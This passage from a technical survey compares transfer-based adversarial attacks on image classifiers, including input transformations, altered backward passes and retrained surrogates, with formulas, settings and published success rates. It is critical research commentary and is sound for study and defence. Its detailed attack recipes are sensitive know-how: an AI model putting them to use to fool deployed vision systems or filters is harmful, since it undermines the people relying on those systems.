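The diversity ensemble method (DEM), a 2020 extension, returns the padded image to its original size, which permits much stronger resizing. It then averages the gradients from several resizing strengths. Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 review that some later attacks that use many copies of the image did not beat DEM.

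DI has since become a default component of other attacks. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested whether it helps on every surrogate. They ran MI with and without DI on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and repeated the DI runs with five random seeds. The targets were Inception-v3, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the average from 76.0% to 65.7%, and success fell on all four targets.

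Jiang and Chen propose that resizing distorts the gradient of any surrogate, but that the variety it adds helps only when the gradient is noisy. Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients, with little noise to average away. This possible explanation has limits, since the effect nearly vanished on the much smaller CIFAR-100 images.

The paper also introduces a switch that measures how much the surrogate's gradient changes when the input changes slightly, and turns DI off if the gradient is already steady. The measurement predicted whether DI would help on seven ImageNet surrogates not used to design the switch, but it had no measured advantage over checking how the surrogate was trained. The main result is more useful than the switch because it contradicts the assumption that more varied inputs always help. Even with DI left on, the adversarially trained surrogate outperformed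 the standard one, at 65.7% against 58.6%.

The translation-invariant method (TI or TIM) shifts the image instead of resizing it. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed it for defended target models. They had compared heat maps of the image regions that drive each network's prediction, and found that defended networks relied on different regions from ordinary ones. A perturbation tied to the regions that matter to the surrogate could therefore miss those that matter to the target. To loosen this tie, they average the loss over shifted copies:

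maximise over x′: Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ·J(Sᵢⱼ(x′)), with i and j running from −k to k

Here Sᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, each of which would need its own gradient. Dong and colleagues replace them all with a single gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for one shifted copy is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back into place:

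∇ₓ J(Sᵢⱼ(x)) = S₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( ∇J evaluated at Sᵢⱼ(x) )

This holds exactly, apart from the image's edges. The shortcut then needs an assumption, which is that for small shifts the gradient at the shifted image is almost the same as the gradient at the original:

∇J evaluated at Sᵢⱼ(x) ≈ ∇J evaluated at x

Substituting this into the weighted sum leaves one gradient, shifted in 225 ways and averaged:

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ·S₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇J(x)) = W∗∇J(x)

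A weighted average of shifted copies is a convolution, so the attack only has to blur the gradient with a small grid of weights W, called the kernel. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have gradient values of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.3, and the kernel weights them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the middle value becomes 0.075 − 0.1 + 0.075 = +0.05. The attack then raises the middle pixel's value along with its neighbours' instead of lowering it.

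Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by translation invariance, a CNN's tendency to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. They shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the average loss of four CNNs changed smoothly and only slightly. But a steady loss does not imply that the gradient stays in place. If shifting an image did not change a network's loss at all, the gradient would move with the image. Moving each gradient back would then restore the original gradient, so averaging over shifts would add no blur. The kernel therefore doesn't accurately approximate that average for a perfectly translation-invariant network. Its benefit may come from the blur itself, which removes fine detail from the gradient and, as Dong and colleagues observed, makes the perturbation smoother.

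The 2019 experiment used the competition images, perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels, ten iterations and a 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to MI raised the average success rate over eight defended models from 14.5% to 29.5%. MI needed one gradient evaluation per iteration, with or without TI. The success rate rose with kernel size up to about 15 × 15 and then levelled off.

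### Dimming, mixing and frequency noise

Lin and colleagues called their pixel-scaling transformation the scale-invariant method (SI or SIM). Despite the name, it does not change the image's size. Its five copies have the same dimensions and progressively darker pixels, and at each step the attack averages their gradients:

g = (1/5)·Σᵢ ∇J(x′/2ⁱ), with i running from 0 to 4

Each copy needs its own gradient, so SI uses 50 gradient evaluations per image over ten steps.

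All three of these transformations work on a single image. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) wanted to add information from other categories. They started with mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Used directly in an attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, mixup raised success on Inception-v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2% and cut success on Inception-v3 itself from 100% to 71.8%. They suspected that the second image had too much influence and that its label pulled the gradient in an irrelevant direction.

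Admix therefore adds only a faint version of the second picture, z, and keeps the original label:

T(x′) = γ·(x′ + η·z)

With η = 0.2, Admix combines a pixel value of 100 in the attacked image with 150 in the added picture to get 130 before scaling. The factor γ takes the same five values as in SI, and each step uses three randomly chosen pictures from other categories, for a total of 15 copies per step. With η = 0, Admix reduces to SI.

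The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Every attack ran for ten iterations with MI as the optimiser and a budget of 16 brightness steps. The surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. The averages below, in per cent, cover all pairs of different undefended networks and all pairs of a surrogate with one of three adversarially trained targets. Like the figures for DI and TI, they are historical.

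| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Undefended targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 10 | 50.9 | 25.0 |
| DI | 10 | 65.0 | 21.7 |
| SI | 50 | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| Admix | 150 | 82.7 | 44.6 |

TI and DI require the same amount of computation, and which one performs better depends on the target models. The experiment probably put TI at a disadvantage on the defended networks, because it used a 7 × 7 kernel instead of the 15 × 15 kernel that Dong and colleagues had found better there.

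Admix gained nearly ten points over SI on the undefended targets, but it also computed three times as many gradients. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing in other pictures and how much from averaging more gradients. Giving SI the same number of gradients would have been awkward. SI has no randomness, so running its five copies three times would return the same gradients, and using 15 copies would require new scale factors.

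The frequency attack of Long and colleagues, which appears in the literature as both the spectrum simulation method (SSM) and the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), relies on the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, whose strengths the attack rescales at random:

T(x′) = IDCT( M ⊙ DCT(x′ + ξ) )

Here ξ is random noise, M holds a random factor for each wave, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and IDCT is the inverse transform, which converts the result back to pixels. Changing one wave alters every pixel it covers, which can be the whole picture. The backward pass multiplies the gradient's waves by the same factors, so a draw that weakens the finest waves also reduces fine detail in its gradient. TI suppresses fine detail every time, whereas SSM randomly varies which frequencies it strengthens and weakens.

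### Transforming the image in parts

DI, SI and Admix apply the same operation to the whole image, so neighbouring parts keep their relation to each other. From 2023, several attacks altered different parts separately. The structure invariant attack (SIA) divides the image into random blocks and applies a separately chosen transformation to each. One block might become darker while the next changes in another way, but the image keeps its overall layout, so the object remains recognisable.

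Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into a few blocks, puts them in a random order and rotates each slightly. Different networks attend to different parts of an object, and BSR is meant to produce a perturbation that doesn't rely on those parts being in their usual places. The usual settings are a 2 × 2 grid, rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and 20 copies per step, or 200 gradient evaluations per image over 10 steps.

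The deformation-constrained warping attack (DeCoWA) stretches and bends the image elastically, which avoids hard block edges. It limits the warping so that local details change shape while the object stays recognisable. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) takes a similar approach, averaging gradients over locally rescaled copies of the image.

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, Wan, Deng and Wang (2025) compared BSR with older attacks as baselines for their own method. They had not invented any of these baselines. They ran the published code on the competition images, with a perturbation budget of 16 brightness levels and ten iterations. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the average success rates on three other undefended CNNs were 31.5% for TI, 58.1% for DI, 71.6% for SI, 84.8% for the optimiser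 PGN and 90.2% for BSR. On three adversarially trained targets, PGN had the highest success rate, 51.1%, compared with 41.7% for BSR.

BSR therefore beat PGN on ordinary networks with half as many gradient evaluations, but did worse on adversarially trained ones. The TI result needs some caution, because TI averaged 44.0% in the Admix experiment, more than twelve points higher, although both experiments used the same surrogate, the same targets and a 7 × 7 kernel. The two sources agree much better on DI, at 58.1% and 59.5%.

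Wan and colleagues' own method does not belong in this comparison. After computing the adversarial image, they transpose it, exchanging rows and columns, and submit the result. This raises the success of existing attacks considerably, but the networks already misclassify 43% to 55% of unperturbed images when these are transposed, compared with at most about 8% when they are upright. Much of the gain therefore comes from the transposition itself. The transposed image also differs from the original by far more than ε, so the method violates the constraint that the other attacks satisfy.

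### Learned and sampled combinations

Some attacks train a network to choose among the many available transformations. In the adversarial transformation transfer attack (ATTA), which Gu and colleagues describe, the network learns to transform the image so that the surrogate's loss falls, which weakens the perturbation. The attack must then find a perturbation that survives this transformation. RAP also optimises against a worst case, but uses a small shift in pixel values rather than a transformation. The adaptive image transformation learner (AITL) instead trains a network to predict which combination of transformations will work best on each image.

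Learning to transform (L2T), from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), makes the choice during the attack. Its premise is that the best transformation changes as the perturbation develops, so a fixed choice is a handicap. L2T keeps a probability for each operation in a pool. At every step it:

1. samples several sequences of operations according to the current probabilities;
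2. averages the gradients over the transformed copies and updates the adversarial image;
3. adjusts the probabilities by policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning technique that makes a choice more likely when it has led to a better result.

The full problem has two levels because the best probabilities and the best image depend on each other. Solving one level completely before each update to the other would take too much computation, so L2T alternates between single steps on each.

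Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, gave up learning the choice and sampled on a large scale instead. Their attack, operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), starts, like SI, from the idea of model augmentation, in which altered inputs stand in for extra surrogates. They imagine a space containing every possible classifier and define the distance between two of them as the difference between their average losses:

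d(f₁, f₂) = |F(f₁) − F(f₂)|, where F(f) is the average loss of f over natural images

The surrogate and the target are both good classifiers, so both have low average loss and lie close together in the space of classifiers. The attacker can't sample this space directly, but can produce classifiers close to the surrogate by adding noise to the surrogate's input or applying a transformation to it.

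This is a reasonable motivation, but it proves little about transfer, so the evidence for OPS has to come from the experiments. Two classifiers that each fail on 5% of images can have a distance of zero even if they never fail on the same image. A small distance therefore does not imply that two models make similar mistakes, or that the sampled neighbours resemble any real target model.

Its objective averages over both kinds of change:

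maximise over x′: E[ J(f(op(x′ + r)), y) ], with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where r is noise and op is a transformation. The noise comes in equal shares from six ranges, the widest of which allows 3ε, or 48 brightness steps when ε is 16. This is twice the range that VT uses. The transformations start from a basic set that contains common data augmentations, SI's scaling and DI's resizing with padding. OPS chains up to four of these together and draws equal numbers of chains of length one, two, three and four. One draw might add noise, resize and pad the image, and then dim it.

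At each step, OPS computes the gradient at the current image, draws Nₑ noise patterns, and draws Nₚ transformation chains for each pattern. It computes a gradient for every combination, averages all Nₑ·Nₚ + 1 gradients and passes the average to MI. With T steps, the cost per image is

T·(Nₑ·Nₚ + 1) gradient evaluations

With ten steps this gives 260 for five draws of each kind, 1,010 for ten draws and 9,010 for thirty.

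Guo and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-18 from 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a budget of 16 brightness steps and ten steps. The targets were three other CNNs (ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121) and four models of the transformer type (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). They ran the baselines themselves, with the settings from the original papers. The success rates in per cent were:

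| Attack | Average over seven targets | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|
| PGN | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| MEF, first version | 71.1 | 43.3 |
| BSR | 74.7 | 41.1 |
| SIA | 75.9 | 42.5 |
| DeCoWA | 78.9 | 56.1 |
| L2T | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| OPS, 260 gradient evaluations | 81.1 | 58.7 |
| OPS, 1,010 gradient evaluations | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| OPS, 9,010 gradient evaluations | 91.3 | 76.3 |

Guo and colleagues state that even the lightest version of OPS beats every baseline, which is true on average but not for every target. On DenseNet-121, SIA reached 99.3% and DeCoWA 98.7%, against 98.6% for light OPS. On average, light OPS leads L2T by only about two points and BSR by more than six. Since BSR normally needs 200 gradient evaluations, computation can explain only a little of the lead over BSR.

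OPS achieves its best results with far more computation. Its middle version uses about five times as many gradient evaluations as BSR and its heaviest about 45 times as many, while no baseline received a comparable increase. It is therefore unclear how much of the large lead comes from the design of OPS and how much from averaging hundreds of gradients at each step. OPS does not need the heavier settings to lead on eight defended models, where its light version averaged 70.9% and the best baseline, SIA, 65.4%.

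The 2026 review also ranks OPS first among input transformations by a wide margin, even though the review's co-author Xiaosen Wang co-wrote the Admix, SIA and BSR papers.

Extra draws bring diminishing returns. Against ViT, OPS succeeded on 71.2% of images with ten draws of each kind, 75.3% with twenty and 76.3% with thirty, while the number of gradient evaluations rose from 1,010 to 4,010 and then 9,010. The two kinds of draw were about equally useful, so Guo and colleagues use the same number of each.

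In Guo and colleagues' comparison on ViT, the older attacks DI and DEM succeeded more often than OPS at short running times. They attribute this to chance, because most of the operators in the OPS pool are weaker than DI's resizing with padding, and an attack that draws only a few operators often misses it. An attacker limited to ten gradient evaluations per image would therefore do better with DI alone than with a small sample from the larger pool.

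## Method papers on changing the surrogate network

Unlike optimisers and input transformations, the attacks in this section modify the surrogate network. Some keep the weights fixed and alter the backward pass, the calculation that carries the loss from the network's output back to the pixels. The surrogate still classifies images exactly as before, but the attack no longer follows the true gradient of its loss. Altering the backward pass requires no training or data. Other attacks alter the weights, which changes both the outputs and the gradients and usually requires both training and data.

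### Skip connections

Many CNNs, including ResNets, consist of residual blocks. Each block computes a correction to its input and adds it on:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The direct route for zᵢ is called a skip connection, and the layers that compute f form the residual branch. In the backward pass, the block multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ is the derivative of the branch. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, proposed the skip gradient method (SGM), which shrinks the branch's part by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

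1 + f′ becomes 1 + γ·f′

If three consecutive blocks each have a branch derivative of 0.5, the ordinary backward pass multiplies the gradient by 1.5³ = 3.375. This factor is the sum of the contributions from eight routes through the blocks. The route that uses only skip connections contributes 1, or 30% of the total. Scaling each branch's derivative by γ = 0.2 reduces the factor to 1.1³ = 1.331 and raises the share of the pure skip route to 75%. The share of the route through all three branches drops from 3.7% to less than 0.1%. The smaller total makes no difference, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. In a real network, the derivatives are matrices, and the branches and skip connections can contribute gradients of opposite sign for the same pixel, so changing their relative contributions can reverse the sign of the total.

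Wu and colleagues got the idea from a small test on ResNet-18. When they ignored the branches of the last two blocks in the backward pass, the success rate of I-FGSM on VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%.

The main experiment used eight ResNets and DenseNets as surrogates, 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the surrogates classified correctly, and a budget of 16 brightness steps. The back-end was PGD (projected gradient descent), a close variant of I-FGSM that usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each attack on the undefended targets ran for ten iterations and was repeated with five random seeds. The value of γ was 0.2 on ResNets and 0.5 on DenseNets. The averages below, in per cent, cover six undefended CNNs other than the surrogate.

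| Surrogate | PGD | TI | MI | DI without momentum | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 32.1 | 43.9 | 54.9 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 70.1 |

These figures are now old, but the comparison is fair in terms of computation because all five attacks need ten gradient evaluations per image. SGM did less well on three adversarially trained targets, where its success rate averaged 26.5% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, compared with 43.1% for TI.

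SGM's success rate depends a good deal on γ. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, SGM succeeded on 44.8% of images with γ = 0.5 and on 57.2% with γ = 0.2. The best value depended mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can choose γ without querying the target. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning it by attacking a second network that the attacker also has.

"Skip Connections Matter" proposes that skip connections carry low-level information that different networks share. It reports that, within each family of networks, attacks transferred better from networks with more skip connections. This is weak evidence, because those networks are also deeper. The gain from changing γ, the factor that scales gradients through the residual modules, on a fixed network is better evidence that the route of the gradient matters, though it doesn't show what information the skip connections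 carry.

### Activation functions and pooling

The next two attacks alter the backward pass at the non-linear layers. The most common of these layers is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In the backward pass, it lets the gradient through only where the input was positive.

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) started from Goodfellow and colleagues' old hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer because deep networks are nearly linear. If so, a more linear surrogate should give better attacks. They first removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and attacked a wide ResNet. The success rate of I-FGSM rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, although the surrogate became less accurate. Retraining the modified network for the best number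 of epochs (passes through the training data) raised the success rate to 91.4%.

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) achieves nearly the same result without retraining, reaching 91.6% in the same test. It runs the forward pass normally, so the surrogate keeps its accuracy, but ignores the later layers' ReLUs in the backward pass, which lets every gradient through. In residual networks, this enlarges the gradient from the residual branches, which would reduce the share from the skip connections. LinBP therefore scales each branch's gradient back to its ordinary size.

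A wrong gradient may make a better attack because the true gradient describes only tiny changes to the image, while an attack moves each pixel value by many brightness steps. A ReLU that blocks the gradient at the original image may become active as the image changes. Consistent with this, LinBP also raised the success rate of one-step FGSM against the CIFAR-10 surrogate itself from 66.7% to 92.5%.

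Guo, Li and Chen tested attacks on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five undefended CNNs as targets. They used 5,000 images, 300 iterations and a perturbation budget of about 13 brightness levels. I-FGSM had an average success rate of 38.6%, SGM with its best decay factor 52.1%, and LinBP 75.5%. The intermediate level attack (ILA), which uses a feature loss, averaged 67.8%.

The backward propagation attack (BPA) follows the same line but replaces LinBP's constant derivative with a smooth one. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, argue that ReLUs and pooling layers cut off gradient information, and that the loss of information harms transfer. For a ReLU with input z, BPA uses the derivative of a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU:

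σ(z)·(1 + z·(1 − σ(z))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The three backward rules differ most for inputs slightly below zero:

| Input to the ReLU | Ordinary derivative | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |

BPA thus lets some gradient through a ReLU whose input is just below zero and almost none through one whose input is far below zero. It treats max-pooling similarly. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the ordinary backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value. BPA divides the gradient among all values z in the window in proportion to e^(t·z), with t = 10 for ResNet-50. If a window contains 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the shares are about 72%, 26%, 1% and 0.5%.

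Wang, Tong and He compared the methods on ResNet-50 with 5,000 images, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, half the usual one. They ran each method on several back-ends. The averages over six undefended CNNs, in per cent, were:

| Back-end | Unmodified surrogate | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2 | 33.8 | 37.6 | 46.6 |
| MI | 33.7 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 |
| VT | 50.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 64.3 |

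LinBP's lead over SGM is much smaller here than in its own paper, and it disappears with VT. SGM was also at a disadvantage, because the experiment used γ = 0.5 on a ResNet, although 0.2 had worked better in the SGM paper. On ResNet-152, using 0.5 instead of 0.2 lowered SGM's result against one target by twelve points. BPA's lead of about 12 to 14 points over SGM with PGD and MI is therefore uncertain, although its improvement over the unmodified surrogate is not.

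Several tests in the paper support the claim that cutting off gradients harms transfer. Randomly blocking more of the gradient lowered success. Smoothing ResNet-50's only max-pooling layer raised MI's average success over all nine targets by 7.6 points. But letting more gradient through does not always help, so the claim cannot be the whole explanation. When Wang, Tong and He replaced a random share of the zeros in the pooling layer's derivative with ones, success peaked at a share of about 30% and then declined.

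Combining the backward rules also raises the success rate. When SGM and BPA were used together with MI, the average was 65.8%, almost eight points higher than with BPA alone. Targeted attacks remained hard. With 300 steps and the small budget, BPA raised the average targeted success of PGD over the same six CNNs from 2.0% to 14.0%.

### Attention in transformers

The BPA paper notes that the method may not apply directly to transformers, which lack the layers it modifies. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and the network computes these weights separately for each image.

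For a single number and two tokens, attention computes

output = a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₂

where v₁ and v₂ come from the tokens and a is the attention weight. A change in the image affects the output by changing the values and by changing the weight, so the derivative has an extra term:

a·v₁′ + (1 − a)·v₂′ + (v₁ − v₂)·a′

The Pay No Attention attack (PNA) drops the attention term from the gradient by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The perturbation therefore works on the content of the patches and not on how the surrogate relates them. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, argue that these relations are highly specific to one model. They tested PNA with I-FGSM on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with twelve attention layers, using 2,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16 brightness steps.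 The success rate on other models was 29.9% with the full gradient and 42.5% when the attack ignored the attention term in all twelve layers. Ignoring it in only some layers gave results in between.

The main experiment combined PNA with PatchOut, which perturbs a random subset of patches at each step, and with a term that favours larger perturbations. It used 1,000 images, four transformers as surrogates and eight as targets. The combined attack had an average success rate of 58.7%, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM, 49.1% for MI and 52.3% for SGM, which also works on transformers because they have skip connections. TI averaged 20.9%, less than I-FGSM. TI assumes that a small shift of the image leaves the gradient almost unchanged. That assumption came from CNNs, and blurring the gradient seems to reduce transfer when both networks are transformers.

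Token gradient regularisation (TGR) removes extreme gradients instead of a whole term. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, start from the same concern as variance tuning, that unstable gradients fit the surrogate too closely. VT steadies the gradient at the input, whereas TGR acts inside the network. At selected layers in each block, it:

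1. multiplies all gradients by a scaling factor;
2. ranks the tokens by their gradient, separately for each channel (one coordinate of the token vectors);
3. sets the k highest and the k lowest to zero before passing the gradient on.

With k = 1, for instance, TGR sets the highest and lowest token gradients to zero, so gradients of +0.9, +0.1, −0.1, +0.2 and −0.8 for five tokens become 0, +0.1, −0.1, +0.2 and 0 before scaling. For the attention weights, which link pairs of tokens, TGR zeroes the whole row and column containing an extreme gradient.

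The experiment again used 1,000 ImageNet images and the same four surrogates as the PNA paper. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that TGR improves on the best earlier attack by an average of 8.8% on transformer targets and 6.2% on CNNs. PNA and TGR both discard part of the true gradient, the opposite of what BPA does in CNNs, so no single rule about preserving gradient information fits both results.

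*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends SGM's decay factor to transformers, automatically designed networks and language models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) introduces forward propagation refinement (FPR), which changes the surrogate's forward pass rather than its backward pass. FPR varies the attention weights and adds a running total of each token's earlier values to its current one, much as MI accumulates gradients. The paper attributes part of the benefit of varied attention to vanishing gradients, which suggests an effect similar to PNA's.

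Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, exploit redundant computation in vision transformers. Their attack, LL2S, alters redundant parts of the data and the model, and learns as it runs how to use the available operations. They tested it on ImageNet against several kinds of transformer, other architectures and vision-language models, and report significant gains over existing attacks. This range of targets is a useful advance on the tests of SGM and LinBP, which covered only CNNs.

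### Retraining the surrogate

Retraining the surrogate has produced much larger gains than changing its backward pass. Retraining can change what the surrogate responds to in an image, while a changed backward pass can only redistribute the gradients that the existing weights produce. But retraining usually requires training images, which makes it harder to use against a service whose training data is private.

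The simplest option is a surrogate that has undergone some adversarial training, whose objective is

minimise over the weights: E[ max J(f(x + δ), y) ], with the size of δ limited

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) proposes slightly robust surrogates, trained with a small limit on δ, for targeted attacks. Benchmarks include an attack based on robust features, called RFA. Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of compute because each training step includes an attack, but some adversarially trained weights can be downloaded. The gain can be large, as Jiang and Chen's comparison of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed.

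### Matching the distribution of images

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate with an objective derived from generative modelling. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that classifiers do well on images like those in their training data and badly on others. An image that no longer resembles its class should therefore mislead many classifiers, whatever their architecture.

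Let p_D(x|y) be the probability density of images of class y. The gradient of its logarithm points towards images that are more typical of the class, so an untargeted attack should step the other way. The attacker can't compute this gradient because nobody knows the density. DRA trains the surrogate so that its own gradient, which the attacker can compute, comes close to it:

minimise over the weights: E‖∇log p(y|x) − ∇log p_D(x|y)‖²

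Here p(y|x) is the surrogate's probability for the correct class, and the gradients are with respect to the image. Multiplying out the square leaves one term that contains both gradients. Integration by parts turns that term into an average over the training images, which no longer involves the unknown gradient. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

E‖∇log p(y|x)‖² + 2·E[ tr(∇²log p(y|x)) ]

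The trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian H. The first term makes the surrogate's gradient small at the training images. The second makes the curvature negative, so that confidence in the correct class falls as the image moves away from a training example. The number of backward passes needed to compute the trace exactly is proportional to the number of pixel values. DRA instead draws a random vector v for each image and estimates the trace as vᵀHv, which equals the trace on average. It adds six times the new objective to the normal classification loss.

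Zhu and colleagues retrained ordinary networks for 20 epochs on the full ImageNet training set. For ResNet-50, each epoch took eight hours on one V100 graphics processor, or 160 hours in total. They then attacked 5,000 validation images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | Average over eight undefended CNNs | ViT-B/16 |
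|---|---|---|
| PGD | 38.6 | 3.8 |
| MI | 53.1 | 13.3 |
| DI | 60.0 | 7.1 |
| SGM | 67.8 | 18.8 |
| PGD on the DRA surrogate | 96.4 | 58.5 |

The baselines date from 2018 to 2020 and are weak by current standards, but the gain from retraining is large. In attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, DRA reached 98.8% success, while the paper lists PGD's success as 52.8% in one table and 43.8% in another. The gain is larger than this inconsistency and far larger than the variation between runs.

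DRA also improved targeted attacks. With 300 steps and ten target classes, it succeeded on 87.8% of images when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 and on 75.9% when transferred to Inception-v3. The best earlier method, which trains a separate generator for each target class, reached 81.1% and 46.5%. A simple iterative attack with a better loss reached 70.8% and 15.5%.

A more accurate classifier is evidently not always a better surrogate for an attack. Retraining lowered the surrogate's accuracy on normal images from 76.1% to 61.1%. Three other retrained versions of ResNet-50, designed for higher accuracy, improved transfer little or not at all. The most accurate of them, at 80.7%, did worse than the original on four of the five targets.

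The paper's explanation of why DRA works is less clearly right. Transfer does fall sharply when training pushes the two gradients apart instead of together. But the same objective also penalises large gradients, which makes the surrogate smoother, and smoothness alone might explain much of the improvement. An adversarially trained surrogate would have been an informative baseline, but all the baselines in the main comparison used ordinary weights.

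### Many weights instead of one

Another approach is to attack many versions of the surrogate from a single training run, which takes less computation than training separate networks. LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training an existing network with a constant, high learning rate, so the weights keep changing instead of settling as they do when a normal run lowers the rate towards the end. It saves copies along the way and attacks the whole collection. *LGV* (2022) reports that the high rate lowers the accuracy of these copies on normal images but improves transfer. The method needs training images and additional training.

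LGV's collection is finite. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a probability distribution over weights, from which the attack can draw new surrogates at every step:

maximise over x′: (1/M)·Σⱼ J(f(x′; wⱼ), y), with each wⱼ drawn from the distribution

The simplest version adds random noise of a fixed size to every weight of an existing network and needs no training or data. In a test on CIFAR-10, it raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 43.1% to 57.4%. As with input copies, averaging over M surrogates takes M gradient evaluations per step.

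Noise can damage the network, so Li and colleagues also retrain it to tolerate changes in its weights. They minimise the loss at the worst weights near the current ones:

minimise over w: max over Δw of L(w + Δw), with Δw limited in size

L is the average loss over the training images. To a first approximation, the worst Δw points along the gradient of L with respect to the weights, so the method doesn't need to search for it. The rest of the calculation involves a Hessian, which the method estimates from the difference between two gradients, as PGN does. RAP applies a similar worst-case objective to the image instead of the weights.

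On CIFAR-10, this retraining raised average success from 57.4% to 79.0%. SWAG, which estimates the spread of each weight from its movement during retraining, raised it to 83.4%. These results separate the effect of random weights from that of retraining, and retraining contributed more.

The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 retrained for ten epochs to attack 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly. The attack was I-FGSM with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the results were averaged over ten runs. The table gives success rates in per cent for the ten other CNNs and for Inception-v3, the hardest target.

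| Attack | What it changes | Average | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 27.7 | 15.6 |
| TI | gradient, by blurring | 34.0 | 22.2 |
| SI | input | 41.7 | 27.0 |
| Admix | input | 42.4 | 23.6 |
| LinBP | backward pass | 52.7 | 30.0 |
| ILA++, a later version of ILA | loss | 62.9 | 41.6 |
| LGV | weights | 72.3 | 45.8 |
| Bayesian surrogate | weights | 91.3 | 73.1 |

The Bayesian surrogate beat LGV by 19 points. LGV is the most suitable baseline because it also trains the surrogate further. The lead over input transformations is harder to interpret because those attacks used an unmodified ResNet-50. The table also predates strong transformations such as BSR and OPS. The 91.3% is not comparable with DRA's 96.4%, because DRA was tested with twice the perturbation budget and on different targets.

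Counting gradient evaluations per image leaves out much of the computation these methods need. The ImageNet training set contains about 1.28 million images, so DRA's 20 epochs process 25.6 million. Even at one gradient evaluation per image, which is an underestimate, that is as much computation as 64,000 PGN attacks. Ten epochs of Bayesian retraining take at least as much, since each update needs two gradients. For a test on 5,000 images, retraining therefore takes far more computation than PGN. This matters less to an attacker who needs millions of adversarial images or finds the retrained weights online, because the weights can be reused.

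A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), randomises the input as well as the weights, which amounts to attacking an unlimited number of surrogates with input transformations.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) describes adversarial weight tuning (AWT), which needs no training set. The attack adjusts the surrogate's weights using the adversarial images it is generating. The adjustment aims for both a smoother surrogate and a flat maximum, so AWT combines the goals of retraining with those of RAP and PGN. An attacker without ImageNet pictures could use it, but would have to spend computation on tuning during the attack instead of once beforehand.

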